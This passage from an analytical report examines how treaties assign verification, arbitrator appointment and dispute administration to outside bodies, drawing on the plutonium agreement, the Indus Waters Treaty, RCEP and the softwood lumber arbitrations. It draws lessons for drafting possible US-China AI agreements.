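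In 2010 the two governments amended the agreement and dropped the fixed stage. The U.S. State Department's *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement as amended by the 2010 Protocol* (2010) keeps the rest of the promise, but the change removed the easiest way to tell whether either side was late. Each side's activities were also "subject to the availability of appropriated funds", which gave a government a partial excuse if its legislature voted no money.

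The drafters allowed for the possibility that the IAEA would not take part. Each government kept the right to inspect the other's disposal programme, and IAEA checks could replace those inspections only if both governments agreed in writing.

On 16 September 2010, five months after signing the amendment, the two foreign ministers asked the IAEA to take on "an important verification role" in a joint letter to its director general (IAEA, 2010). The aim was a set of legally binding agreements, according to *United States and Russia request safeguards for their excess plutonium* (2010), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent nuclear experts. A US official told *Arms Control Today* that the three sides had been exchanging drafts and should finish within the year, though they still had to settle how the IAEA would gain access to sensitive sites ("Accord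 Seen Near on Verifying Disposition").

They still had not concluded an agreement when Russia suspended the plutonium deal in October 2016, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) traces the suspension largely to a US decision to change its disposal method without Russia's consent. RFE/RL's *Putin Signs Law Suspending U.S.-Russian Plutonium Agreement* reported that the Russian law of 31 October also set preconditions for resuming the deal.

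Before the suspension, both governments probably met their duty to seek an agreement with the IAEA. They asked promptly and negotiated over actual drafts, and failing to reach an agreement in six years does not by itself prove a breach. The deal's other soft commitments worked similarly. ExchangeMonitor's *Russia, U.S. Have Not Violated Plutonium Disposal Agreement, State Dept. Says* (2018) reports that the US State Department found neither country in violation in 2018, although both had missed a non-binding target to start disposing of plutonium that year.

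A party can still ask the body for help with the party's own material. In December 2016, soon after the suspension, the United States announced that it was beginning consultations with the IAEA on monitoring the disposal of six tonnes of plutonium not covered by the Russian deal, ExchangeMonitor reported. This monitoring could reassure others about US plutonium, but it would not let anyone check Russia's.

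On 27 October 2025, President Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia from the agreement, according to Interfax's *Putin signs law on Russia's withdrawal from plutonium disposition agreement with U.S* (2025). The amended text allows early termination only if both governments agree in writing, so it matters whether the agreement was ever in force. IPFM says it was not, because Russia never officially published its 2011 ratification law. The official US treaty series, in *Protocol amending the agreement of August 29 and September 1, 2000* (2010), gives 13 July 2011 as the date the amendment took effect. The US date fits the text better, since entry into force depended on the governments notifying each other in writing, not on publication in Russia.

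A firm deadline would have made a breach easier to see, but not necessarily easier to fix. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives states without nuclear weapons 18 months from the start of negotiations to bring a safeguards agreement with the IAEA into force. North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 and was plainly late by 1987, but its agreement took effect only in April 1992.

### What each formula achieves

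The verb is a strong clue to what the parties intended. The ICJ took "shall" in the climate treaties as a sign of a binding duty. But in a passage of the Paris Agreement on how ambitious national plans should be, it also read "will" as more than a hope. A drafter who wants to avoid creating a duty should therefore say so rather than rely on a softer verb.

| Formula | Effect on the body | Effect on the parties | Main weakness |
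|---|---|---|---|
| "The body shall" | None until it accepts, then usually a duty to deliver the result | They agree to use this body and recognise its work | It looks like a guarantee, but if the body declines, nobody may be in breach |
| "The body shall endeavour to" | None until it accepts, then a duty to try | They agree to use this body and tolerate some delay or failure | They cannot count on a date, and a breach is hard to prove |
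| "The parties shall use best endeavours to ensure that the body" | None, and it may refuse | Each owes the other a serious effort | The body can refuse although both parties tried, and the text may not say how much effort is enough |
| "The parties request the body to" | An invitation, which it can accept, decline or answer with conditions | They have asked, but may owe each other nothing more | Nobody has promised to pay, cooperate or ask again |
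| "The body may" | Permission to act, or a right if the parties intend one and the body assents | They normally have to let it act | The body may never use the permission |

"Shall endeavour" is most useful for deadlines. If an institution "shall" appoint an arbitrator within 20 days and takes 21, the losing side may argue that the appointment was invalid. If it "shall endeavour" to meet the deadline, that argument is much weaker. For an essential task, such as checking a limit on training runs, the parties need a firmer promise from the body in the separate agreement.

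"Request" and "may" work best alongside a duty on the parties. A request suits a body that did not help to write the treaty, but the parties should also promise each other to cooperate if the body agrees. Permission to enter a data centre likewise needs a matching duty on the government to grant access, as in the Geneva Conventions.

### Is a promise to try worth anything?

Many people dismiss best-endeavours wording as empty because a government that does not want inspectors can write polite letters, attend every meeting and still let the talks fail.

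A dispute between the European Union and South Korea gives this objection some support. *And So It Begins* explains that each side promised in their trade agreement to "make continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the core conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. The EU complained that Korea had not made such efforts for four of them, and it asked for a panel of experts in July 2019, when the agreement had been in operation for eight years. The panel cleared Korea on this point in January 2021. According to *Adjudicating Sustainability Standards under FTAs*, it took into account the steps Korea had taken and the "best endeavor" nature of the promise. A government can evidently move slowly without breaking such a duty.

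But the panel did review Korea's conduct, and it accepted the EU's argument that the promise was legally binding, as the business news site Opportimes reported. In the Guyana and Suriname case, the tribunal went further and found that both governments had failed to make the required effort. So if a treaty provides for an independent tribunal, a promise to try gives each party the right to have that tribunal examine the other's conduct.

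Review may also change what a government does. Korea ratified three ILO conventions in 2021, and *The EU-Korea Labour Dispute* attributes this to the dispute. The dispute was probably not the only cause, since President Moon Jae-in had promised ratification before the EU brought its case.

The promise is much weaker if nobody can rule on whether it was kept. Under the plutonium agreement, disputes went to a joint commission that decided by consensus, so either government could block a finding against itself. The AI arrangements that the United States and China announced in September 2026 are voluntary, and adding "best endeavours" to their text would not create a legal duty.

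A ruling may also change little. *The EU-Korea FTA Labor Dispute*, an analysis by the US law firm Steptoe, notes that compliance with the panel's recommendations is voluntary in a case like Korea's. Guyana and Suriname were each found to have broken their duty, but neither received compensation. A breach is also hard to prove, because much of the relevant conduct takes place in private talks.

The objection is strongest when the body refuses for reasons of its own. Both governments may have tried as hard as anyone could ask and still have no inspector. Best-endeavours wording cannot solve that problem, so the treaty also has to set out what happens after a refusal.

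### A model clause

The following clause combines a general duty to try with a few steps that are easy to check. It assumes a binding treaty between two states, with a dispute procedure that neither state can block.

> Each Party shall use its best endeavours to ensure that [the body] performs the tasks in Annex A. At a minimum, each Party shall send [the body] a written request within 30 days of this Agreement's entry into force, negotiate the necessary agreement with it in good faith, and pay half of its agreed costs. If [the body] has not accepted those tasks in writing within 180 days of entry into force, or later stops performing them, the Parties shall carry out the interim checks in Annex B until a body that both approve has accepted the tasks and begun work.

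- "Each Party" gives each government its own duty, so neither can hide behind the other's inaction.
- "Shall use its best endeavours to ensure" commits the governments to what they can control, and lets a tribunal draw on the 2011 and 2025 opinions.
- "Performs the tasks in Annex A" keeps the duty alive after the body accepts. A government that obstructed the work later would still have to answer for it.
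- "Shall at least" makes the listed steps a minimum. A government cannot complete them and then stop trying.
- "Send it a written request within 30 days" is an obligation of result, which either side can prove with one dated letter. Because each government sends its own, neither can cause delay by refusing to sign a joint one.
- "Negotiate the necessary agreement with it in good faith" covers a government that turns up to talks only to prevent a result.
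- "Pay half of its agreed costs" prevents a government from pleading that its legislature voted no money.
- "Has not accepted those tasks in writing within 180 days" fixes the date on which the fallback begins, without an argument over whose fault the delay was.
- "Or later stops performing them" covers a body that accepts the work and then withdraws.
- "Shall carry out the interim checks in Annex B" keeps some verification going without the body, much as the plutonium agreement kept each side's own right to inspect.
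- "Until a body that both approve has accepted the tasks and begun work" protects each government from an inspector it does not trust. If one of them rejects every candidate, the interim checks simply continue.

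## Naming someone to appoint arbitrators and experts

An arbitral tribunal cannot hear a dispute until its members have been chosen, and a government that expects to lose has good reason not to choose any. Many treaties therefore name an appointing authority, which chooses arbitrators when a government does not.

The appointing authority has little work to do. It reads a short request, finds out who is suitable and available, and signs a letter. It does not decide which government is right.

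A treaty's dispute process can fail completely if the treaty has no appointing authority. In 2000 Mexico asked for a panel under the North American Free Trade Agreement to rule on its access to the US sugar market, and the United States did not name its panellists. The agreement allowed the missing names to be drawn by lot from a standing list, but the governments had never completed the list for this kind of dispute, so the panel never sat. *Barriers to Panel Composition in RTA Dispute Settlement* (Falls, 2022) examines this tactic, known as panel blocking, across regional trade agreements. Blocking appointments can also disable a standing court. The appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States kept objecting to new members.

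### The 1947 peace treaties

The Allies' 1947 peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania required the three countries to respect human rights and set out the same procedure for disputes. A dispute went first to the heads of the US, British and Soviet missions in the country's capital. If they did not resolve it within two months, either side could take it to a commission with one member from each side and a third whom they chose together. If the two sides could not agree on the third member within a month, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. The commission would decide by majority, and its decisions would be binding.

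By 1949 several Allied governments, including the United States and Britain, were accusing the three countries of suppressing basic freedoms. The three replied that there was no dispute and named no commissioners. In October the UN General Assembly put a series of questions to the International Court of Justice. The court gave the first answers on 30 March in its *Advisory Opinion Concerning the Interpretation of Peace Treaties* (1950). It advised, by eleven votes to three, that disputes existed and that the three governments had to appoint their commissioners. None had done so thirty days later.

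In its *Advisory Opinion of 18 July 1950 (second phase)* (1950), the International Court of Justice then held, by eleven votes to two, that the Secretary-General could not get a commission of two started by appointing the third member anyway.

The court relied first on the order of events in the clause. Each side names a commissioner, the two sides then try to agree on a third, and the Secretary-General appoints one only if they fail. Supporters of an appointment argued that "third member" meant the neutral one, who could be appointed first. The court conceded that the words could literally mean this, but it found the usual order more natural and saw no sign that the parties had wanted to depart from it.

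The Secretary-General's power also came solely from the parties' agreement, so the court read it strictly. The parties had provided for a failure to agree on a third member, but not for what the court called the "much more serious case of a complete refusal of co-operation". An appointment would have produced a two-member commission instead of the three-member one they had agreed on. The one national commissioner could have blocked any decision, although the treaties called for majority rule, and the commission's findings would have carried less moral authority.

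The court agreed that the three governments were responsible for a breach, but held that a breach could not widen the Secretary-General's powers. An obvious objection is that this lets a government benefit from breaking its promise, but the court said its duty was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them". It treated tribunals that lose a member midway and carry on as a different case, because they had been validly formed.

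Another objection was that the ruling would endanger the many arbitration clauses with the same wording. The court replied that drafters had often provided for a failure to agree on a neutral member but rarely for a party's refusal to name its own commissioner, and that the few who did evidently knew that interpretation alone could not fill the gap. This reading of the text is hard to fault. The court was less convincing when it called the risk of refusal small because each party normally wants its own commissioner on the tribunal. A government that rejects the whole proceeding does not want one, as India and China have both since shown.

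A drafter can avoid this result by changing the condition that lets the appointing authority act. If the condition is "if any seat is empty 60 days after the request" instead of "if the parties fail to agree on the third member", the authority can fill the absent government's seat as well as the neutral one. The treaty can also declare the tribunal validly formed without the missing members if enough of the others are in place.

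### RCEP's chain of appointers

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), an Asia-Pacific trade agreement whose members include China, Japan and Australia, uses the wider trigger. Article 19.11 of its *Dispute Settlement* chapter provides for three panellists and two outside appointers. The last column of the table below assumes that the complaining government takes every step as early as it can.

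| Step | Time allowed | Days since the panel request |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides begin talks on how to compose the panel | 10 days from receipt of the request | 10 |
| If they have agreed no procedure, either may give notice that it is invoking the default one | After 20 days from receipt of the request | 20 |
| The complaining government names a panellist | 10 days from receipt of the notice | 30 |
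| The responding government names a panellist | 20 days from receipt of the notice | 40 |
| The two sides agree on a chair | 35 days from receipt of the notice | 55 |
| The WTO's Director-General fills every empty seat | 30 days from a request by either side | 85 |
| The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration takes over and sends both sides a list of candidates | "Promptly", then 15 days for replies | 100, plus the time needed to draw up the list |

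The task passes to the Secretary-General if the Director-General is unavailable or does not act within the 30 days. The Secretary-General must send the governments a list of at least three names. Each government may strike out those it objects to and rank the rest, and the Secretary-General then appoints from the names left on any list returned, following the rankings. If this method fails for any reason, the Secretary-General may choose freely. A government that ignores the list or crosses out every name therefore gives up its influence over the choice but does not stop the appointment.

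About 100 days is quick for a dispute between states, although a complaining government will usually have spent 60 days in consultations beforehand. The clause is weak in one respect, because either side may turn to the Director-General only "within a further period of 25 days" after the first 35, and Article 19.11 does not settle what happens if both miss that window. A responding government could argue that the complaint has to start again. Allowing a request "at any time after 35 days" would have been safer.

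Each government also bears the cost of the panellist it appoints, which *RCEP dispute settlement* (2021), a commentary on a trade law blog, calls "fraught". Direct payment may make a panellist look like one side's employee. A treaty should also settle who pays when someone else appoints a panellist for an absent government.

### The Permanent Court of Arbitration and the UNCITRAL rules

The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) is an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague, founded under an 1899 convention. Despite its name, it has no bench of judges, and its staff instead support tribunals that the parties set up case by case. The PCA's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025) gives its membership as 125 states, which include the United States and China. In June 2025, the PCA's caseload included 7 arbitrations between states and 95 under investment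 treaties or national investment laws.

Parties can adopt the arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, the UN Commission on International Trade Law, as a ready-made procedure by referring to them. Under these rules, the usual role of the PCA's Secretary-General is to designate an appointing authority, the person or institution that appoints the arbitrator. If the parties have not agreed on an appointing authority within 30 days of a proposal, either may ask the Secretary-General to designate one. If that authority refuses or fails to act in time, the Secretary-General can designate a substitute. To save a step, the parties can name the Secretary-General as the appointing authority from the start.

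The UNCITRAL rules avoid the 1950 problem, in which one side could block a tribunal by refusing to name its arbitrator. If one side names an arbitrator to a three-member tribunal and the other does not name its own within 30 days, the first side can ask the appointing authority to name the second arbitrator.

RCEP nevertheless excludes the UNCITRAL rules from its final step, in a footnote. This is probably so that the Secretary-General picks the panellists directly, using RCEP's own list method, instead of designating someone else to pick them. Drafters should choose their verb with equal care, since "designate an appointing authority" and "appoint the arbitrator" describe different jobs.

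### The Indus Waters Treaty

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divides the use of six rivers between India and Pakistan. The World Bank brokered the treaty and also signed it, but only for the purposes of certain articles and annexes that give it tasks, including those on settling disputes. The Bank is therefore not wholly an outside body, though the duties over the rivers bind only India and Pakistan.

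A neutral expert, who must be a highly qualified engineer, can resolve disputes over listed technical questions, and a court of arbitration can resolve any dispute about the treaty. Each government fills two of the court's seven seats, and the other three go to "umpires": a chairman, an engineer and an international lawyer.

If the governments cannot agree on the umpires within 60 days, they draw lots to decide who will choose them. The treaty lists two office-holders for each seat:

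- for the chairman, the UN Secretary-General or the World Bank's president;
- for the engineer, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or the rector of Imperial College London;
- for the lawyer, the Chief Justice of the United States or the Lord Chief Justice of England.

If one government stays away from the draw, the other can ask the Bank's president to name somebody to conduct it. The court can begin work once all three umpires and at least two of the other four arbitrators are present. Either government can therefore obtain a working court of five without the other's help, which the 1947 treaties did not allow.

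### The pause of 2016

Pakistan used this procedure on 19 August 2016 to challenge the designs of two Indian hydroelectric plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. Pakistan named two arbitrators, but India named none. On 4 October India asked the World Bank to appoint a neutral expert instead. According to the Bank, both governments wanted a ruling on the same designs but through different mechanisms.

The Bank's general counsel drew the lots on 10 November, with Pakistan present and India absent. Under the draw, the Bank's own president would choose the chairman, the head of Imperial College would choose the engineer and the US Chief Justice would choose the lawyer. On 12 December the Bank's president announced a "pause" in appointing both the chairman and the neutral expert. The treaty requires the chairman to be chosen first unless the parties agree otherwise, so the pause also held up the appointment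 of the engineer and the lawyer, and Pakistan had no other office to turn to.

The Bank stopped because it feared that an expert and a court working on the same questions would contradict each other and endanger the treaty. The treaty gave it no power to choose between the two. India could also point to the treaty's text, under which the provisions on arbitration do not apply to a matter "while it is being dealt with by a Neutral Expert".

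The pause lasted more than five years, until 31 March 2022, and disadvantaged Pakistan. Pakistan had asked for an order halting construction at both plants, but India opened Kishenganga in 2018 while there was no court to hear the request. By the time the process resumed, one of Pakistan's arbitrators had taken on other commitments. In October 2022 the Bank appointed Sean Murphy, a US law professor, as chairman of the court and Michel Lino, an engineer, as neutral expert.

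India refused to recognise the court. In the Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Competence of the Court* (2023), the five members unanimously rejected India's objections, including a complaint that the court had been wrongly formed. They also kept India's two seats open for another seven days, but India did not fill them.

The award's discussion of the Bank's conduct is its most useful passage for drafters. The court called the Bank's role "ministerial", meaning that the Bank carries out set steps and has no discretion over whether to take them. The Bank may check that a request comes from an authorised official and invokes the right provisions. It must then act immediately, leaving the expert and the court to settle any argument about which procedure applies. Only a joint request from India and Pakistan can justify a delay.

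This is a sound account of what an appointing authority should do, but it came too late to help Pakistan. The Bank was not a party to the arbitration, and the court ordered nothing against it. Signing the treaty had not been enough to make the Bank do its task. A deadline for the Bank, with another office to take over if the Bank missed it, would have helped Pakistan more than the Bank's signature.

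### Since India suspended the treaty

On 23 April 2025, the day after gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan ended its support for cross-border terrorism. In June, the court ruled that the announcement did not affect its power to hear the case. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the court's secretariat, the judges relied on the settled rule that events after a case begins cannot remove a tribunal's jurisdiction. They added that letting one government suspend a case would defeat the purpose of compulsory arbitration.

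The court continued without India. It issued a general interpretation of the treaty's rules on plant design in August 2025. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) reports a further award on 15 May 2026 about how much water the plants may store.

On 31 August 2026 the court issued two more decisions, holding that the treaty remains fully in force and ordering India not to pour concrete above specified levels on parts of the Ratle dam, according to The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules*. The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026) attributed the rulings to the PCA itself. This mistake is common, and it may matter to the PCA because it needs both sides' trust.

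India rejected the decisions the same day. Its foreign ministry said they would have no effect on India's actions, according to Hindustan Times' *Pact born out of Partition*. The ministry's statement, which ThePrint quotes, also named the World Bank as the body that had set up the "so-called court". An office that appoints arbitrators can evidently be drawn into the dispute even if it takes no view on the merits, and some offices may decline the task for that reason.

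According to *The river in between* (Khan, 2026), India was still rejecting the ruling on 22 September, when it dismissed Pakistan's letter to the UN Security Council. India's position had not changed by 10 October.

The neutral expert's work has continued, although The Indian Express reported that it had stopped after India's announcement. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Press Release* of 31 July 2026 describes a revised programme for the remaining proceedings. In *India and Pakistan's water treaty was active for more than six decades*, Ranjan expects the expert's decision by July 2027 and notes that the limits on the Ratle dam will last until 90 days after that decision.

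The appointment clause eventually worked, producing a court that India could neither block nor dismiss, but it could not make India attend or obey. Ranjan thinks the rulings may still help Pakistan win diplomatic support, as a 2016 award on the South China Sea helped the Philippines against China.

### Choices for the drafter

An office is usually a better choice than a named person, because an agreement may outlast anyone it names. Imperial College has changed its name and its head's title since 1960, and its head still made the appointment in 2022. It is still worth adding "or the successor to that office". The drawback of naming an office is that nobody knows who will hold it when a dispute arises. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, who began a second term as the WTO's Director-General in September 2025, has both US and Nigerian citizenship. Her US citizenship is no obstacle in an RCEP dispute, but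 China might object to it in a dispute with the United States. The Indus list would be worse for those two countries, because it includes the US Chief Justice.

A nationality bar should cover the appointing official as well as the arbitrators, with a deputy of another nationality ready to act. Even that may not be enough, because a party can still object to an official from a third country. When China boycotted the South China Sea case, Shunji Yanai, the Japanese president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, filled the empty seats, as the law of the sea convention provides. The appointments were valid because the convention excludes only nationals of the parties, but Chinese officials used Yanai's nationality to attack the arbitral tribunal because Japan has its own island dispute with China. The United States and China could deal with this by exchanging short lists of acceptable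 offices before they sign, while neither knows who will bring the first case.

For the arbitrators, RCEP bars the chair from being a national or resident of either side, or a national of another member that has joined the case, unless the two sides agree otherwise. The other panellists can be nationals of either side. This compromise is sensible for AI because a bar on all US and Chinese nationals would exclude many of the people who understand the largest training runs. If several offices appoint separately, the treaty should also limit how many arbitrators can share a nationality. Two of the five members of the Indus court are Americans, and China would not accept that in a dispute with the United States.

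Every deadline should start from an event that one side can prove alone, such as the receipt of a dated request. The treaty should also set a deadline for the appointing authority, let it appoint members in any order, and provide that a late appointment is still valid.

Two appointing offices are probably enough. Each extra one adds about a month and another chance to argue over whether the previous office failed to act. It matters more that the last office can choose freely if the parties do not cooperate, as in RCEP, and that every office on the list has agreed in writing to serve. That written agreement should say that the office will not judge whether the case is admissible. If the treaty offers both an expert and a tribunal, it should say which goes first when one government requests the expert and the other requests the tribunal.

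Appointees' qualifications need the most care when the dispute is technical. RCEP requires panellists chosen by an outside appointer to know international law and trade, but it calls for experience in the dispute's subject only from the chair, and only "wherever possible". That standard suits disputes about tariffs better than disputes about AI training runs. The Indus treaty reserves one seat for an engineer and asks the head of an engineering college to choose that person, so that someone with relevant expertise judges the candidates.

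Appointers tend to choose people they know. The head of Imperial College chose Wouter Buytaert, a hydrologist at Imperial, and the Chief Justice chose Jeffrey Minear, who had been his counsellor for many years. Nobody has shown that either was biased, but in AI many of the best-qualified people work for the developers, hold shares in them or depend on them for research funds. An appointment clause for AI experts should require them to have recent practical experience of the matter in dispute and to disclose all such ties. It should also require that everyone be paid at the same rate from a joint account, as at the Indus court, so that no expert depends on one government for a fee.

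## Having an outside institution run disputes between states

An institution that administers a dispute stays involved until it ends, while an appointing authority only has to appoint the arbitrators. The LCIA administered disputes under the 2006 lumber agreement, and outsiders can see how it did so because the United States and Canada agreed to publish the pleadings and awards.

The United States and Canada had long been arguing over lumber. Canadian provinces own most of the country's forests and charge companies a fee to cut the trees. US producers say the fees are so low that they amount to a subsidy, and Canadians reply that the fees follow the market. The Congressional Research Service's *Softwood Lumber Imports from Canada* lists US subsidy investigations in 1982, 1986 and 1991, which led to a Canadian export tax and later a US import duty.

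Under the 2006 agreement, the United States dropped its duties and Canada promised to restrain exports whenever the price of lumber fell to US$355 or less per thousand board feet. Some Canadian regions chose an export charge of up to 15%, and others chose a charge of up to 5% with a monthly quota.

### A timetable of 317 days

Article XIV of the *Softwood Lumber Agreement* sets out the dispute procedure and gives a time for nearly every step.

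| Step | Time allowed | Running total in days |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments consult | 40 days from the request for consultations | 40 |
| Each government nominates an arbitrator | 30 days from the start of the arbitration | 70 |
| The two arbitrators nominate a chair | 10 days | 80 |
| If they do not, the LCIA "shall endeavour" to nominate one | 20 days | 100 |
| The LCIA "shall endeavour" to appoint all three | 5 business days, or about 7 calendar days | 107 |
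| The tribunal "shall endeavour" to issue its award | 180 days | 287 |
| A government in breach puts matters right | At most 30 days | 317 |

The total assumes that the complaining government files on day 40 and that every step takes all the time allowed. If the two arbitrators agree on a chair, the total falls to 297 days. This is quick for a dispute between states, but a large AI training run could start and finish during the consultations alone.

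The process could also take longer than 317 days, because the LCIA and the tribunal control 207 of those days and only have to try to meet their dates.

If a government nominates nobody within its 30 days, the LCIA Court, the institution's appointing body, "shall nominate that arbitrator", but Article XIV sets no date for this. The ten days for choosing a chair start only once the second arbitrator has been nominated, so the whole timetable would wait for the LCIA. The omission is odd, because a silent government is the most likely cause of delay and the drafters set target dates for the LCIA's other tasks. Adding "within 10 days" would have fixed it.

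### How the drafters protected the two governments

The LCIA can revise its arbitration rules at will, so the United States and Canada adopted the rules in force on the day they signed, 12 September 2006, and excluded later amendments unless both agreed to them. The precaution turned out to be unnecessary because the LCIA did not replace those rules, the 1998 edition, until October 2014, after the last lumber ruling. It would matter more in an agreement meant to last for decades, although the institution's staff would then have to run cases under rules they no longer used for anyone else.

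No citizen or resident of either country could be an arbitrator. A German professor chaired the first tribunal, and the other two members were a British barrister and a Belgian professor.

The two governments also struck out Article 21 of the LCIA rules and the matching article of the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, both of which let a tribunal appoint its own experts. So the arbitrators had to rely on the economists the governments hired, and this affected the first two cases.

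While the agreement lasted, neither government could take a dispute under it to the WTO or to a panel of governments under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The agreement also suspended lumber investors' right to bring their own NAFTA claims about it. Several forums had heard earlier rounds of the dispute at once, which let each side cite whichever ruling it preferred.

The governments set aside US$10 million in advance for the arbitrators, hearings, transcripts and the LCIA's costs. The money came from a fund for a joint industry council, so a losing government could not stop a case by withholding its share. Each side paid for its own lawyers and experts, and the tribunal could not order the loser to pay the winner's costs.

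That rule on costs may have conflicted with English law. The governments chose London as the legal seat of the arbitration, which made it subject to the Arbitration Act 1996. The Act restricts agreements about who will pay for a dispute if they are made before the dispute arises. The tribunal in the first case noticed the possible conflict, but neither government had raised it, and the tribunal applied the clause as written. The Act also allows some court challenges to an award whatever the parties agree, although Article XIV rules out "any appeal or other review". Drafters who choose a seat should read that country's arbitration law before writing the rest of the clause.

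The most important protection was a remedy that the governments could apply themselves. A tribunal that found a breach had to give the government at fault up to 30 days to cure it. In the same award, it had to set an adjustment to the export limits in case the breach wasn't cured. The adjustment would be a higher export charge or a smaller quota if Canada was at fault, and a lower charge or a larger quota if the United States was. If Canada neither cured its breach nor made the adjustment, the United States could collect customs duties up to the equivalent of what the tribunal had set. Either government could bring a further case about whether the breach had been cured or the adjustment was correct. That case would go to the same arbitrators where possible, with a target of 60 days for the award.

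### The quota case, 2007 to 2009

The United States asked for consultations on 30 March 2007 and filed its case on 13 August, three months later than it could have. It complained that Canada had left out an adjustment to its forecast of US demand, which determined how much lumber each region could export. The tribunal ruled on 3 March 2008 that the adjustment did not apply to the regions that paid the higher charge, but that Canada should have made it for the quota regions from 1 January 2007. Canada had started six months late, so the quotas for those months were too high.

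The two sides had agreed to leave the remedy for a later stage, and it proved much harder to decide. Canada argued that it had nothing left to cure because it had corrected the calculation on 1 July 2007. It said the agreement worked like WTO law, which does not allow retroactive remedies, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Softwood Lumber Arbitration and Retrospective Trade Remedies* (2009) explains.

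The LCIA tribunal rejected Canada's argument in its *Award on Remedies* of 23 February 2009. It reasoned that international law presumes a state must repair the harm done by a past breach, and that nothing in Article XIV was strong enough to displace that presumption. Under Canada's reading, either government could break the agreement, continue the breach throughout the arbitration and escape all consequences by stopping within 30 days of the award. But the tribunal conceded that the remedy procedure was "ill suited" to a breach that had already ended, and that the drafters might never have considered such a breach.

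The tribunal was probably right about the purpose of the agreement, but two governments should not have to litigate for a year over the meaning of "cure". The same problem would arise in most disputes about training under an AI agreement, because a training run that broke a limit would often be over before a tribunal could meet. The drafters should specify what a government owes for a breach that has already stopped.

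The United States proposed four adjustments. Canada's economist criticised all four and offered no alternative. The arbitrators, who could not appoint their own expert, acknowledged that the governments and their economists knew far more about the lumber trade than they did. They chose the most convincing US proposal, reasoning that it only had to be economically plausible and consistent with the agreement. Their choice suggests that a government that declines to propose a remedy risks having its opponent's imposed. Canada had to collect an extra 10% on exports from the quota regions until it had raised C$68.26 million, of which C$4.36 million was interest.

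Instead of imposing the charge, Canada offered the US government US$36.66 million on 27 March 2009, according to *Tribunal Finds Canada Failed to Cure Breach of the Softwood Lumber Agreement* (2009), a press release from the Office of the US Trade Representative. The United States refused the offer and later imposed its own 10% duties. On 2 April, Canada asked the tribunal to rule that its offer had cured the breach.

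The tribunal ruled against Canada in September. It held that a payment from one government to the other could not cure the breach, because it would have no effect on exports. The United States could keep its duties until they had raised US$54.8 million, the equivalent of the sum in the February award. The Government of Canada (2009) said that it was disappointed, noted that it could not appeal further and promised to comply. The remedy clause worked despite Canada's resistance because the United States could collect the money without help from Canada, the LCIA or a court.

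### Ontario and Quebec, 2008 to 2011

The United States filed a second case on 18 January 2008, before the tribunal in the first case had ruled. It argued that Ontario and Quebec were giving their lumber companies tax credits and other aid that cancelled out part of the export limits. On 20 January 2011 a tribunal found that some of the programmes broke the agreement. It cleared many others, according to the Government of Canada's *London Court of International Arbitration ruling on softwood lumber* (2011).

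This tribunal had no expert of its own, so after the hearing it ordered the two sides' economists to write a joint report. They still disagreed about some methods and figures, but they agreed on the basic structure of an economic model, which the tribunal used to calculate the charges. *Canada's Statement of Case*, a later pleading, gives these as an extra 0.10% on Ontario's exports and 2.60% on Quebec's. The model predicted that the charges would raise about US$59.4 million by 12 October 2013, when the agreement was due to expire. The United States had asked for at least C$217 million.

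The prediction was far too high. The U.S. Lumber Coalition, which represents US producers, said that the charges had raised less than US$20 million by mid-2013. The two governments had extended the agreement to October 2015, and the United States argued that Canada should keep collecting the charges until they raised the full amount. Canada replied that the tribunal had ordered fixed rates for a fixed period, not a sum of money.

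In September 2013 the governments agreed to put this single question to the tribunal. It ruled for Canada on 26 March 2014, and Canada said it would refund what it had collected since the original expiry date (CSCB, *Softwood Lumber Tribunal Ruling*, 2014). The lesson for drafters is that an award containing a rate, an expected sum and an end date should specify which of them determines when the remedy stops, and whether extending the agreement makes any difference.

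### British Columbia, 2011 to 2012

The last US case concerned timber from public land in the interior of British Columbia. USTR said the province was wrongly grading timber as salvage ("grade 4") and selling it below the prices the agreement allowed. The United States asked for arbitration on 18 January 2011.

Canada accepted that much more timber was being graded as salvage but blamed the mountain pine beetle. The beetle had devastated more than half of the province's pine forests, and trees that it kills develop deep cracks within two or three years, according to *Firm Delivers Clean Sweep for Canada in Softwood Lumber Dispute*, a notice from Hughes Hubbard, the law firm that acted for Canada. The case took four rounds of written argument and a two-week hearing, with statements from six witnesses of fact and nine experts. On 18 July 2012 the tribunal ruled that Canada had not circumvented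 the agreement (Government of Canada, *A welcome victory for workers in B.C.’s lumber industry, says Minister Fast*, 2012), and it ordered no charge.

### How long the cases took

The stages in Article XIV add up to 247 days from filing to award. The table below compares that with the actual time, using dates from the awards, government announcements and the archive of filings in the Government of Canada's *Softwood Lumber Archived Content Related to Dispute Settlement Proceedings*.

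| Ruling | Outcome | Charge or duty | Days from filing | Target in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota case, breach (March 2008) | Canada in breach for quota regions only | Left for the next award | 203 | 247 |
| Quota case, remedy (February 2009) | Canada must compensate for the past breach | 10% until it raises C$68.26 million | 560 | 247 |
| Canada's payment offer (September 2009) | The offer was not a cure | US duties of 10% until they raise US$54.8 million | 179 | 60 |
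| Ontario and Quebec (January 2011) | Some programmes in breach | 0.10% and 2.60% | 1,098 | 247 |
| British Columbia (July 2012) | No breach | None | 547 | 247 |

Only the first ruling met its target, and it left the remedy undecided. In the quota case, Canada's 30 days to fix the breach ended about two years after the request for consultations, compared with 317 days in the timetable. Some of the delay was the governments' choice, because they kept talking for three months longer than required and then asked the tribunal to split the case.

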